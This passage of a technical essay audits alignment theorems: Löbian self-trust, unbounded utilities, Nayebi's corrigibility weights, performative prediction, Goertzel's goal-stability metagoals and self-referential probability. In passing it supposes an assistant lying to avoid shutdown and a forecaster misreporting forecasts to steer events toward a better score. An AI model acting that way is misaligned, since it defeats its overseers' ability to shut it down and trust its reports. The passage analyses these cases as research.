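The unbounded horizon matters because of step 1. At a known last step there is no next situation, so an agent that reasons soundly must press, and earlier agents can rely on that. Without a last step, each agent relies on the next and none has to press. The value is discontinuous here too, since pressing at step n has value 1 for every n, but never pressing, which is the limit of these policies, has value 0.

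Step 3 requires the agent to trust its own proofs. If those proofs use a formal theory T, then T has to prove that whatever T proves is true. By Löb's theorem, if T proves "if S is provable, then S is true" for some statement S, then T already proves S. T therefore proves that waiting is fine before anyone has promised to press. It also proves 0 = 1, so it is inconsistent. A deadline can't help the agent, because an inconsistent theory proves everything, including that waiting at the last step is fine.

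Fallenstein and Soares discuss several ways out:

- **No self-trust.** ZFC, the standard axioms of mathematics, does not prove that its own theorems are true. An agent that uses ZFC cannot take step 3, so it presses. But it also cannot justify a rewrite that keeps the same proof system, even an obviously safe one. Fallenstein and Soares call this the Löbian obstacle.
- **A descending chain.** Let T₀ be ZFC, and let each later theory add the axiom that the theorems of the one before are true. An agent that uses T₇ can trust a successor that uses T₆. After seven rewrites it reaches T₀ and can justify no more.
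- **An endless sequence.** Fallenstein had found an infinite sequence of sound theories in which each trusts the next, but only for statements of the form "at every time, this holds", where a program can check each time. "The AI never destroys the world" can take this form. "Someone presses the button at some time" cannot, so step 3 is unavailable for it.

Discounting makes the endless sequence more useful because the weight left after t steps limits how much the remaining rewards can add. An agent can therefore state "this action has at least the discounted value of the default" as a claim about every t, which allows indefinitely many rewrites if the rewards and weights are computable.

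Discounting also blocks the paradox directly. If γ = 0.99 and pressing gives a reward of 1, waiting is worth at most 0.99, so no sound proof can show that waiting is as good as pressing. Agents also can't keep waiting forever on a vaguer expectation that some successor will press. If the first agent waits because it expects 0.8 from its successors, then the successor k steps later must expect 0.8/0.99ᵏ. By k = 23 that exceeds 1, the most any agent can get. The drawback of discounting is that a harm 1,000 steps away gets a weight of only 0.00004, which few people would want in an agent that could cause lasting damage.

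Fallenstein and Soares consider these solutions partial. They also report that an attempt to replace proofs with probabilities led to almost the same paradox.

### Utility without an upper limit

If utility has no upper limit, its expected value may not be finite. Suppose outcome n has probability 1/2ⁿ, for n = 1, 2, 3, and so on. The expected utility is 2 if outcome n has utility n, but infinite if it has utility 2ⁿ, because every outcome then contributes 1 to the sum. Unbounded utility can therefore still have a finite expected value if probability falls fast enough as utility grows.

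*Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) proved that if an agent like AIXI has a utility function with no upper bound, every policy has an expected utility that is infinite or undefined. The theorem assumes that the agent gives positive probability to every computable environment, with lower bounds that a program can compute. It also assumes that utility depends on what the agent perceives, and that a program can find perceptions with a utility above any given level. If utility is also unbounded below in the same way, expected utility is always undefined. An earlier paper, *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007), showed that a computable utility function has convergent expected utilities if and only if it is bounded.

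The proof compares how fast utilities grow with how fast probabilities shrink:

1. Number all programs, and let B(n) be the largest output of any of the first n that halt. For every computable function, B(n) is larger infinitely often.
2. For each n, take the program that outputs B(n). Build an environment that matches everything the agent has seen so far and then delivers a utility of at least B(n).
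3. The probability of this environment is at least 1/r(n), where r is computable.
4. B(n) is at least r(n) infinitely often, so infinitely many environments contribute 1 or more to the sum.

Experience doesn't help the agent, because these environments fit all its past observations. It cannot use expected utility to prefer one policy to another, and the phrase "the optimal agent would" has no meaning for it.

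De Blanc lists four possible changes. Each has a price:

| Change | Result | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Bound the utility | Every expected utility is finite | Beyond some point, better outcomes add almost nothing |
| Exclude some computable environments | The sum can converge | No evidence can convince the agent that it is in an excluded environment |
| Use an uncomputable utility, such as the length of the shortest program that generates the perceptions | Expected utility is finite although utility is unbounded | The agent cannot compute how good an outcome is |
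| Let utility depend on more than perceptions | The theorem no longer applies | Convergence needs a separate proof |

De Blanc suggests that bounding utility may be the simplest way to guarantee that expected utilities exist. But a bound doesn't guarantee that one of them is highest. The payoffs of the button that pays 1 − 1/n, for example, are bounded by 1, but none is the highest. Wyeth and Hutter instead require utility to be continuous, which means that a long enough initial part of a history must determine its utility to within any given tolerance. With finitely many actions and perceptions, the space of histories is compact, so a continuous utility is also bounded, by the extreme value theorem. Continuity then guarantees both finite expected utilities and a best policy, but it rules out goals that depend on the infinite future, such as having the button pressed eventually.

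*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026), which models AI systems that design their successors, states conditions like these explicitly. In its model, the fitness of the population can converge to a single level. Expected utility then converges to the utility at that level if average utility is a bounded, continuous function of fitness. Without a bound, a share of programs that shrinks to 0 can still pull the average down without limit. For example, if a share 1/n of the programs in generation n have utility −n², they contribute −n to the average. According to the paper, the theorem has no direct counterpart when fitness itself is unbounded.

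### Absolute priorities and the continuity axiom

Designers often want an agent to put safety first and consider the task only afterward. No agent that maximizes expected utility can fully do this. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent whose preferences satisfy a few axioms chooses as if it maximized expected utility. One of these, the continuity axiom, requires that if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, then some gamble between A and C, with both outcomes possible, is exactly as good as B.

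Let A be a finished task without a safety violation, B an unfinished task without a violation, and C a violation. An agent that gives absolute priority to avoiding violations prefers A to B, but it prefers B to any gamble between A and C, however small the chance of C. No such gamble is as good as B, so the continuity axiom fails and no utility function represents these preferences.

Giving violations a large finite weight produces different behavior. Suppose a violation carries a penalty of 10,000 and completing a task adds 1. If the task has a one-in-20,000 chance of a violation, the expected penalty is only 0.5, so the agent accepts the risk. Over 20,000 such tasks, the chance of at least one violation is 63%. The agent accepts any risk below one in 10,000, and raising the weight to a million only lowers that threshold to one in a million.

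Without the axiom, a best policy still exists if safety and task scores are continuous on a compact space of policies. The policies with the highest safety score form a closed set, which is also compact, so one of them has the highest task score. But any difference in risk, however small, now decides the choice. If working carries a risk of 1.001 in a billion and sitting idle carries 1 in a billion, the agent sits idle however valuable the task is. Estimated risks almost never tie exactly, so the task's value would almost never affect what the agent does.

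Designers can instead cap the risk, for example at one in a million, and let the agent do the task as well as possible within the cap. A finite weight can also reproduce an absolute priority if risks cannot be arbitrarily small. For example, if every action carries either no risk or a risk of at least one in 20,000, an agent with a weight above 20,000 will not take any risk for a gain of 1.

### How Nayebi ranks safety above the task

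Corrigibility is an agent's willingness to accept correction and shutdown. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proves theorems about an assistant that can act at once, switch itself off, or wait for a person to approve its action or shut it down. The assistant has five utilities, listed from highest to lowest priority:

- U₁, deference: 1 for waiting and −1 for acting or switching off
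- U₂, access to the off switch: 0 if the assistant leaves it unchanged, and negative otherwise
- U₃, truthfulness: 1 if every message is true and −1 otherwise
- U₄, low impact: between −1 and 0, with 0 for no impact
- U₅, the task: between −B and B

Nayebi calls this combination lexicographic, which normally means an absolute priority. But the assistant maximizes the expected value of a weighted sum, α₁U₁ + … + α₅U₅, so it satisfies the continuity axiom. The priority comes from gaps between the weights, which must decrease from α₁ to α₅ and satisfy

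α₁ > α₃ + α₄/2 + Bα₅

α₃ > α₄/2 + Bα₅

α₄ > 2Bα₅/c

where c is the smallest impact penalty above 0.

The proof replaces a bad move, acting, with a good one, waiting. This raises U₁ by 2, which adds 2α₁. The other terms can lose at most 2α₃ + α₄ + 2Bα₅, which is less than the gain by the top condition. The bound B is essential because no finite weights could outweigh an unlimited task reward. U₂ is always 0 because Nayebi defines the shutdown states to include every state that the switch leads to, so every switch counts as working. In the proof, access to the switch follows from the assistant's waiting.

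Here c corresponds to the smallest possible risk. If B = 1 and c = 1/20,000, α₄ must be more than 40,000 times α₅. Nayebi argues that c exists because the penalty takes finitely many values. This is true if there are finitely many observations and messages. But in general, the penalty compares expected values, which can change continuously with the assistant's beliefs. If penalties can be arbitrarily small, no finite weight is large enough.

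The theorem needs a similar condition for truthfulness but lacks one. It concludes that every message of an optimal assistant is true, but a message's truth can depend on facts the assistant cannot observe. Take B = 1, c = 1 and weights of 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1, which meet all three conditions. Suppose the person approves an action only if the assistant says it is safe, and that statement has a 1 in 20,000 chance of being false. Approval is worth 1, refusal is worth 0, and no message has any impact penalty. Making the statement lowers weighted expected truthfulness by 4 × 2/20,000 = 0.0004 and raises the task score by 1, so the optimal assistant makes it even though it is occasionally false.

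The proof doesn't cover this case because it replaces only the false messages with true ones, and the assistant can't tell which messages are false. One repair is to divide the right side of the condition on α₃ by the smallest positive probability that a message is false. In the example, α₃ would then have to exceed 50,000. Another repair is to define truthfulness by what the assistant knows.

### Nayebi's bounds over many steps

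Nayebi extends the result to T steps with discount factor γ. A breach now might pay off later, so the theorem requires each safety margin to exceed the most that later steps could add:

2Mγ/(1 − γ), where M = α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + Bα₅

Nayebi states that suitable weights exist for any γ below 1/3 if c = 1. But raising the weights also raises M. The margin for low impact is at most α₄, while M is more than 4α₄ because three of the other weights are larger than α₄. The requirement can therefore hold only if γ is below 1/9, and including the margin for deference lowers the limit to 1/11. With γ that low, the assistant values a reward at the next step less than a tenth as much as the same reward now.

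For larger γ, Nayebi suggests clipping the rewards. If clipping keeps each step's total reward between −m and m, a margin can be at most 2m, while later steps can contribute as much as 2mγ/(1 − γ), so the requirement still fails when γ is 1/2 or more.

The theorem also bounds the chance of a breach when the assistant's learned utilities or its planning are imperfect. The bound multiplies the error by 1 + 1/γ + … + 1/γ^(T−1), among other factors. For ten steps and any γ below 1/11, that sum exceeds 2.5 billion. Nayebi's abstract describes the error in the learned utilities as a mean squared error, but the theorem assumes a limit on the error in every history, a much stronger condition.

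The restriction on γ does guard against a real problem. The assistant earns α₁ whenever it waits. If deference earns nothing after shutdown, as the definition suggests, then at γ = 0.99 staying on can be worth up to 99α₁ in later rewards for deference. A lie that prevented shutdown would reduce the truthfulness reward by only 2α₃.

A better repair is to keep awarding full safety scores after shutdown. If the assistant can also always wait, say only what it knows to be true and avoid any impact, it can get the highest safety scores at every step. It can then gain only task reward from a breach, at most 2Bα₅/(1 − γ). For any γ below 1, large enough safety weights make the loss in safety score greater than this gain. At γ = 0.99 and B = 1, this requires α₁ and α₃ above 100α₅, and α₄ above 200α₅/c.

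Nayebi's guarantee that people benefit over many steps also has a gap. It allows for errors only if g, the lowest expected task utility at any step without a breach, is at least B. Since B is the maximum, g can at most equal it, and the permitted error is then 0. This happens because the proof assumes shutdown could be worth as much as B per step. If shutdown is worth 0, g can replace g − B, and the guarantee allows for some error whenever g is positive.

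Nayebi proves that, over an unlimited horizon, no program can decide for every agent and environment whether the agent will ever breach corrigibility, because such a program would solve the halting problem. For a limited number of steps, Nayebi proposes sampling runs and passing the agent if the estimated breach rate is below 1/4. The stated goal is a breach probability of exactly 0, but an agent that breaches in one run out of ten would usually pass. Even without the noise that Nayebi adds for privacy, a tester would need about 60,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a breach that occurs once in 20,000 runs.

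*Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) assumes finitely many states and objectives between 0 and 1, so every objective has a highest value. Even so, when the state space is large and samples are limited, rare states with high losses still go largely unexamined.

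## Checking a claim that forecasts or goals settle down

Some arguments about AI depend on a process settling down. A forecaster might revise its forecasts until people's reactions no longer make them wrong, or a system that rewrites itself might arrive at goals it no longer changes. Such a stable state is a fixed point, so these arguments usually rely on a fixed-point theorem. But "it settles down" can mean any of four claims, each of which needs its own support: that a stable state exists, that there is only one, that the process reaches it, or that it is a good state to be in.

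### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Suppose a traffic service announces the share p of drivers who will use a bridge tomorrow. Some drivers avoid the bridge when the forecast is high, so the actual share is 0.8 − 0.6p. A forecast of 0.8 produces a share of 0.32. If the service announces each day's result as the next forecast, the next three results are 0.61, 0.44 and 0.54. The distance from 0.5 shrinks to 60% of its previous size each day, so Banach's theorem applies. The only correct forecast is 0.5, and after ten days the service's forecast is within 0.002 of it.

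If drivers react more strongly, so that the share is 1.1 − 1.2p (kept between 0 and 1), 0.5 is still the only correct forecast. But each day's error is now 20% larger than the last, until the forecasts alternate between 0 and 1. A service that knows the formula can solve for 0.5 and announce it at once. Otherwise, it can reach 0.5 quickly by moving its forecast only halfway toward the latest result each day.

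If every driver uses the bridge when the forecast is below 0.5 and avoids it otherwise, the share of drivers using it jumps from 1 to 0 when the forecast reaches 0.5, and every forecast is wrong by at least 0.5. If the drivers' limits are instead spread evenly from 0.4 to 0.6, the share falls continuously as the forecast rises, and a forecast of 0.5 is correct.

People may also copy one another. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) uses bank runs as the example. Suppose the share of customers who withdraw their money is 3p² − 2p³ when the forecast is p. Forecasts of 0, 0.5 and 1 are then all correct. If each new forecast is the share who withdrew after the last one, forecasts that start at 0.45 fall toward 0, and forecasts that start at 0.55 rise toward 1. Forecasts of 0 and 1 are equally accurate, but a forecast of 1 ruins the bank because it leads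 everyone to withdraw.

| Reaction to forecast p | Correct forecasts | Result of repeated correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 − 0.6p | 0.5 | Converges to 0.5 |
| 1.1 − 1.2p, kept between 0 and 1 | 0.5 | Ends up alternating between 0 and 1 |
| 1 below 0.5, and 0 from 0.5 upward | None | Alternates between 0 and 1 |
| 3p² − 2p³ | 0, 0.5 and 1 | Converges to 0 or 1, unless it starts at 0.5 |

### Can a theorem about continuous quantities apply to voters?

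In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, used Brouwer's theorem to show that a public forecast of a social event can be right even when people react to it. If the outcome is bounded and varies continuously with the forecast, at least one forecast equals the outcome that follows from announcing it. Grunberg and Modigliani considered a market in which the price depends on the announced forecast, and Simon considered election polls. They were answering a common argument that such forecasts can never be right because people react to the forecast, the forecaster corrects for the reaction, people react to the correction, and so on forever.

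The theorem doesn't require the corrections to converge. Grunberg and Modigliani (1965) corrected the philosopher Roger Buck on this point in *Reflexive Prediction*, calling his mistake a tempting one. They had also described boundedness and continuity as sufficient but not necessary in their original conclusion, which Rochberg (1967) reproduces in *Some Comments on the Problem of Self-Affecting Predictions*.

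In 1982 Karl Egil Aubert objected to Simon's use of continuous variables, since votes come in whole numbers. He added that mathematics alone cannot establish what is possible in society, and that past elections had already shown that a published forecast can come true. John D. Barrow repeated the first objection in a 1998 letter to the *Times Higher Education Supplement*, writing that Brouwer's theorem "simply cannot be applied to discrete systems like choices". The economist Steven Durlauf thought that this objection missed the point. Simon replied to Aubert and later returned to the subject in *On the possibility of accurate public prediction* (1997). Grunberg still held in *Predictability and Reflexivity* (1986) that most self-defeating forecasts have at least one correct alternative.

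The objection is right if taken literally. If the only voter always does the opposite of what the forecaster announces, no announcement is correct. The same problem can occur with a large electorate if the forecaster announces only the winner. If candidate A gets 45% of the vote when the forecaster names A and 55% when the forecaster names B, both announcements are false.

Forecasts of the number of votes are different because a bound on how much voters react to the forecast can replace continuity. Suppose there are n voters and raising the forecast by one vote changes the result by at most k votes. A forecast of 0 cannot be too high, and a forecast of n cannot be too low. So either some forecast is exactly right, or there are two neighboring forecasts where the lower one is too low and the higher one is too high. The difference between result and forecast changes by at most k + 1 between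 these two forecasts, so at least one of them is wrong by at most (k + 1)/2 votes. If k = 1, that is one vote, even with a million voters.

Simon's conclusion therefore holds approximately for a real electorate if k is small compared with n. If one extra vote in the forecast can make everyone change sides, the bound is half the electorate, as with the drivers who all had the same limit. Rounding has a similar effect. If the reaction has Lipschitz constant L and the forecaster rounds to multiples of h, the multiple nearest a fixed point is wrong by at most (L + 1)h/2. For the reaction 0.8 − 0.6p and forecasts in whole percentages, the error is at most 0.8 percentage points. With L = 50, the error could be 25.5 points.

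Modeling each voter's choice as random can also restore continuity. If the probability of voting for A varies continuously with the forecast, so does the expected share. When a million people vote independently, the actual share typically differs from the expected share by 0.05 percentage points or less. The post *Fixed points and free will* applies the same idea to one agent that hears a forecast of its own action probabilities. If the agent's response is continuous, some forecast is correct, and the post acknowledges that this result depends entirely on the continuity assumption. For a single agent, though, a correct probability of 0.5 doesn't help anyone predict the action.

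Aubert's other objections are weaker. A past success shows that one forecast came true, while the theorem covers every reaction that satisfies its hypotheses. Whether a real public's reactions satisfy them is a question of fact, as Aubert's point about mathematics implies. Grunberg and Modigliani thought that the conditions normally held. But Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that even in otherwise well-behaved economies, a statistically correct forecast may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data.

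Even when a correct forecast exists, the forecaster may not be able to find it. Palacio-Vera points out that the forecaster must know how people react, including how far they believe the forecast. If half the drivers ignore the traffic service, a forecast of p leads to an actual share of 0.8 − 0.3p, so the correct forecast is about 0.62. If the service still announces 0.5, the actual share is 0.65.

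### Retraining a model on data it has changed

A bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call such predictions performative. They study what happens when developers deploy a model with parameters θ, collect the data that result, train the best model for those data, and repeat. A model is stable if this retraining returns the same model. Their convergence theorem uses three numbers:

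- **Sensitivity, ε.** Moving the parameters by a distance d moves the distribution of the data by at most εd. The distance between distributions is the smallest average distance one has to move probability to turn one into the other.
- **Smoothness, β.** The gradient of the loss (its slope in each parameter) changes by at most β per unit of change in the parameters or in the data.
- **Strong convexity, γ.** The loss curves upward at least as fast as the parabola γx²/2.

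If ε < γ/β, there is exactly one stable model, and retraining converges to it from any start. The proof compares two deployed models that are a distance d apart:

1. Their data distributions are at most εd apart.
2. By smoothness, the gradients of the two average losses therefore differ by at most βεd at any given model.
3. By strong convexity, a gradient changes by at least γ per unit of distance from the minimum, so the two minima are at most βεd/γ apart.
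4. Retraining therefore has Lipschitz constant εβ/γ, which is below 1, and Banach's theorem applies.

The traffic forecast is a special case. Its only parameter is the forecast, and squared error has β = γ = 2, so the Lipschitz constant equals ε, which is 0.6.

Perdomo and colleagues show that no condition can simply be dropped. With squared error and an outcome of 1 + εθ, no stable model exists when ε = 1. When ε = 2, the only stable model is −1, but retraining from 0 gives 1, 3, 7 and so on. Strong convexity is needed even when the outcome reacts only weakly to the model. In their example, the loss is yθ, the outcome y is εθ, and θ lies between −1 and 1. The only stable model is 0, but from any other start retraining alternates between 1 and −1, even if ε is a millionth. In a third example, retraining fails to settle because the loss has a kink.

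Retraining can still converge when the condition fails. In the bank-run example, ε is 1.5 and β/γ is 1, yet repeated forecasts converge from every starting point, though not always to the same value.

The condition can be very strict for ordinary models. Perdomo and colleagues simulated loan applicants who change features such as their number of credit lines to look less risky. The condition for retraining held only when ε was 0.01. Strong convexity came from a penalty on large parameters, with γ equal to 1,000 divided by the number of records. Since β was at least 2, γ/β could be at most 0.05 with 10,000 records.

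To stay within δ of the stable model, the finite-sample theorem requires ε < γ/(2β) and a number of records per round that grows like (1/(εδ))ᵐ, where m is the number of values in each record. With ten values and εδ = 0.1, that factor is ten billion.

### What remains under weaker conditions

Proving that a stable model exists requires much weaker assumptions than proving that retraining converges to one. If the set of parameters is compact and convex, and the loss is continuous and convex in the parameters, a stable model exists for any finite ε. The proof uses Berge's theorem to show that the set of best models is upper hemicontinuous, then applies Kakutani's theorem. It gives no reason to expect that retraining will find a stable model.

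For neural networks, convexity is the assumption most likely to fail, because the loss is usually not convex in the weights. Suppose each model is a number between −2 and 2, the loss of model φ is (φ² − 1)² + yφ, and deploying model θ produces the outcome y = θ/100. The best new model is negative if θ is positive, positive if θ is negative, and either 1 or −1 if θ is 0. No model is the best one for the outcome it produces, so none is stable. This happens even though the outcome changes only slightly with θ and both the loss and the outcome are continuous.

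*Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) relaxes the original setup by letting the data depend on a network's predictions instead of its parameters. This makes sense because people react to what a model predicts, and two networks with different weights can make the same predictions. Squared error is strongly convex in the prediction, even when it isn't convex in the weights. An auditor should still check whether the set of available prediction functions is convex, because averaging the outputs of two networks may require a larger network.

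Other work keeps the original conditions. For example, *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2025) builds its methods on retraining with a smooth, strongly convex loss and a Lipschitz reaction.

The original theorem also assumes that deploying the same model always produces the same data. *Performative Learning Theory* (2026) uses a more general setting, in which the next data depend on both the model and the current data. The added dependence on current data can keep forecasts from settling down. Suppose the next average outcome is a constant plus 0.5 times the last average outcome plus 0.6 times the forecast, and each forecast is the last average outcome. With either influence alone, deviations from the steady value would shrink, but together the two multiply every deviation by 1.1 each round.

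### Accurate, stable and best

A stable model is the best one for the data it produces, but another model may do better on the data it produces itself. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a biased coin. For one choice of parameters, a forecast of p makes an event happen with probability 0.45 + 0.3p. The only stable forecast is 0.643, with an expected squared error of 0.230. A forecast of 0.75 makes the probability 0.675, so the forecast is inaccurate, but its expected squared error is 0.225 because it makes the event more predictable.

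Perdomo and colleagues prove that a stable model and a best model are at most 2Lε/γ apart, where L is the Lipschitz constant of the loss in the data. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, warn that stable models can still be far from optimal. The results are consistent because the bound is large when the data react strongly to the model (large ε) or the loss is nearly flat (small γ). Miller and colleagues therefore minimize the loss on the data each model produces, and give conditions under which that problem is convex.

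The same issue affects how developers reward an AI forecaster. A strictly proper scoring rule, such as a squared-error penalty, gives a forecaster the highest expected score for reporting its true belief, provided the report does not affect the event. But the post *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions* reports that a forecaster maximizing such a score may misreport its beliefs when its forecast affects the event, even if a fixed point exists.

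A misreported forecast can have a large effect on the world. Suppose an event has probability 0.05 + 0.9p after a forecast of p. The only correct forecast is 0.5, and repeated correction converges to it. Its expected penalty is 0.25. A forecast of 1 gives the event a probability of 0.95 and has an expected penalty of only 0.05, and a forecast of 0 does equally well. A forecaster that maximizes its score therefore chooses one of these extremes. Its forecast is wrong by only 0.05, but the event's probability becomes 0.95 or 0.05 instead of the 0.5 it would have been under the correct forecast.

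The post considers a forecaster that optimizes its prediction while treating its model of the world as given. Training on historical data might produce such a forecaster. If it expects a probability of 0.95 after announcing 1, it moves its forecast toward 0.95, because it ignores how the move affects the event. It can settle only at a fixed point. Ignoring its effect on events removes the incentive to manipulate them for a better score, but the forecaster could still settle at a bad fixed point, such as predicting a run in the bank-run example.

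### Goals in a system that rewrites itself

Goertzel (2024), in *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, applies fixed-point theorems to future AI systems that can change their own code and goals. He proposes giving such a system a metagoal, which is a goal about how its other goals may change. If G(t) stands for the goals at time t, the first metagoal is to make

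d(G(t + N), G(t)) < c · d(G(t), G(t − N))

for a fixed c below 1. Each change in goals must therefore be smaller than the previous one by a fixed factor. (The sign should be ≤, since a system whose goals have stopped changing cannot satisfy <.) Goertzel argues that this makes the system's overall development a contraction on average, so that it approaches a unique stable regime.

Goertzel assumes that the space of possible goals has a distance d but specifies neither the space nor the distance, and the meaning of the result depends on both. Suppose goals are texts and d counts single-character edits. With c = 1/2, each change must be less than half the size of the previous one, so a change of eight edits can be followed by a change of at most three, then one, then none, and the text soon stops changing. But two edits turn "minimize harm" into "maximize harm". A distance based on behavior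 would be more informative, but someone would have to define it for every situation the system might face.

The settled goals may also be far from the original ones. If the first change has size 1 and c = 0.9, the changes can add up to 10.

The larger gap is that the metagoal's inequality compares a system's goals with its own earlier goals, while Banach's theorem requires any two starting points to move closer together. Pressure toward smaller changes does not necessarily reduce the differences between systems, although Goertzel argues that it does. Suppose goals are numbers from 0 to 1, and at each step a system moves halfway to 0 if its goal is below 0.5 and halfway to 1 otherwise. Each change is half the previous one, so the metagoal holds with c = 0.6. Yet a system that starts at 0.49 approaches 0, and one that starts at 0.51 approaches 1.

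Part of the claim holds without Banach's theorem. If a system meets the inequality at every step and the space of goals is complete, its goals converge, because the sizes of the remaining changes have a finite sum. But this doesn't establish which goals it reaches, or whether a small error in the initial goals stays small.

Goertzel expects random events to keep disturbing the goals, so that the system settles into small fluctuations of roughly constant average size. The changes then cannot keep shrinking by a fixed factor, so the metagoal must fail regularly.

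### A stable distribution without stable goals

Because of this randomness, Goertzel looks for a fixed point among probability distributions over the system's states, not among the states themselves. This makes continuity more plausible, because the probability of a decision can change smoothly even when the decision itself jumps. For a finite machine with fixed transition probabilities, Brouwer's theorem guarantees a fixed distribution, because the distributions form a compact, convex set and the update is linear.

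For the same reason, we can learn little about a machine's goals from a fixed distribution. A machine that switches between two opposite goals at every step still has a fixed distribution, which gives each goal a probability of 1/2.

Goertzel's second kind of metagoal allows goals to keep changing, but by at most k per interval. He relies here on Schauder's theorem, which extends Brouwer's to infinite-dimensional spaces, and concludes that at the fixed point, small nudges "never accumulate into large shifts". But limiting the size of each change does not limit how far goals can drift over time, even when there is a fixed point. Suppose the possible goals form a circle, and at each interval the system moves a hundredth of the way around in a random direction. The uniform distribution is fixed, yet after 10,000 intervals the system's net movement is typically about a full turn.

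Under this metagoal, the system should try to make it highly likely that the compactness, convexity and continuity conditions hold, so satisfying the theorem's hypotheses becomes part of the system's task. Goertzel argues for compactness on the grounds that limits on processors and energy restrict the states a system can explore over a given period. This argument is sufficient for a digital machine with a fixed memory. But Goertzel's default models are infinite-dimensional, where a bounded set need not be compact, and the argument no longer holds if the system acquires more hardware.

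The theorem also requires that the map always send the set into itself, so "highly likely" is not enough. Even a small chance of leaving the set in each interval adds up over time, as it does for a machine that noise can push out of its checked region.

Schauder's theorem, like Brouwer's, gives no method for reaching the fixed point. Goertzel proposes an intelligent search, in which the system simulates possible changes to itself and rejects those that lead to instability. Such a search can succeed where applying the map repeatedly fails, as with the map 1 − x. But the system would have to predict the behavior of versions of itself that do not yet exist, and Goertzel expects this approach to suit mainly minds with vast computing resources.

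The search also yields only an approximate fixed point, which may be far from an exact one. For example, suppose a map adds 0.001 to each number from 0 to 1,000, capping the result at 1,000. It moves every point by at most 0.001, but its only fixed point is 1,000. A system that starts at 0 and follows this map would look almost stable at every step, yet it would eventually reach 1,000.

In the most flexible versions, the system may also change its metagoal and the distance itself. Goertzel then introduces a fixed "super-metric" and assumes that, under it, the changes shrink or the space is compact. He doesn't prove this assumption, which is the earlier unproved hypothesis applied to a larger space.

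Goertzel concedes much of this. He lists seven ways the contraction argument could fail, including a metagoal that is too weak, rare but extreme events, sudden jumps, several stable outcomes, and later self-modifications that work around the metagoal. He describes the Schauder argument as "not a strict proof" and hopes to bias a system's development rather than guarantee its outcome.

An auditor would class the claim of a unique stable regime as repairable if someone could show that different starting points contract toward each other. The Schauder argument does not guarantee stable goals, because its conclusion holds even for a machine that reverses its goals at every step. Goertzel calls for experiments on existing systems. A useful experiment would start copies of a system with slightly different goals and measure whether those goals move closer together as the copies modify themselves.

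## Checking theorems about systems that assign probabilities to claims about themselves

A forecast about drivers or voters can fail because people react to it. Other claims depend directly on the probability the forecaster assigns. One example is the sentence "This system gives this sentence a probability below 0.5," which is true if the system gives it a probability below 0.5 and false otherwise. A system that could look up its own probability would have to correct any value below 0.5 to 1 and any other value to 0, so every value it assigned would need correcting.

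Campbell-Moore (2015), in *How to Express Self-Referential Probability*, argues against banning sentences that refer to their own probability. The paper gives the example of a politician, Smith, who says that he doesn't have high credence in anything the next prime minister says today. If Smith becomes the next prime minister, his remark is about itself, though nothing in its wording shows this. Self-reference is just as hard to avoid in formal languages. By the diagonal lemma, if a language contains arithmetic and a symbol for probability, then for any property it can express, some sentence is true exactly when that sentence has the property.

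### The diagonal argument

Suppose a system has three states, and each state answers yes (1) or no (0) about every state:

| | About A | About B | About C |
|---|---|---|---|
| State A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| State B | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| State C | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The answers on the diagonal are 1, 1, 0. Reversing them gives the rule 0, 0, 1. No state gives these answers, because the rule differs from state A's answer about A, B's answer about B and C's answer about C. The same construction works for any table, finite or infinite.

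William Lawvere generalized the pattern in 1969. Let h(x, y) be the answer that state x gives about state y, and let n be any map from the set of answers to itself.

1. Consider the rule that answers n(h(y, y)) about each state y.
2. If some state x represents this rule, then h(x, y) = n(h(y, y)) for every y.
3. Setting y = x gives h(x, x) = n(h(x, x)), so h(x, x) is a fixed point of n.

If the system represents every rule, then every function n from the set of values to itself has a fixed point. Negation on {0, 1} has none, so no system can represent every yes-or-no rule. Tarski used this pattern to prove that no language with enough arithmetic contains its own truth predicate, because such a language would also contain a sentence that is true exactly when it is not true.

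If the answers are probabilities and all the rules and the map n must be continuous, then n has a fixed point by Brouwer's theorem, and the contradiction disappears. The contradiction returns if the rules and n are allowed to be discontinuous, or if the answers lie on a circle, where n can be a quarter turn, which is continuous but has no fixed point.

The absence of a contradiction does not show that such a system exists. That requires a separate proof.

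### A language with its own probability function

Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász gave such a proof for sentences of a formal language in *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*. Although a language cannot contain its own truth predicate, it can contain its own "subjective probability" function, as MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) put it. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.)

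They start with a theory T, such as the standard axioms of mathematics, and add a symbol P for probability. An assignment of probabilities is coherent if it comes from spreading probability over complete, consistent theories, each of which settles every sentence. The probability of a sentence is then the share of these theories in which it holds. The assignment should also describe itself correctly, which Christiano and colleagues express as a reflection principle. For every sentence φ and all rational numbers a and b:

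if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1

Let G be a sentence that is true exactly when P(G) < 0.5.

- If P(G) were 0.3, the principle would give probability 1 to "0.2 < P(G) < 0.5". That implies G, so P(G) would be 1.
- If P(G) were 0.7, it would give probability 1 to "0.5 < P(G) < 0.8". That implies that G is false, so P(G) would be 0.
- If P(G) = 0.5, there is no contradiction, because the principle applies only to intervals with 0.5 strictly inside them.

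G is the sentence "P(G) < 0.5", and the system assigns it probability 0.5. The system is certain that P(G) lies between 0.4999 and 0.5001, but gives only probability 0.5 to P(G) being less than 0.5.

The strict inequalities are essential. If the principle used ≤, we could take a = b = 0.5. The system would then be certain that P(G) is exactly 0.5, so G would have probability 0.

### Where the proof needs a closed graph

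The proof looks for an assignment that agrees with its own description:

1. Let A be the set of coherent assignments that give every axiom of T probability 1. A mixture of two such assignments is another one, so A is convex.
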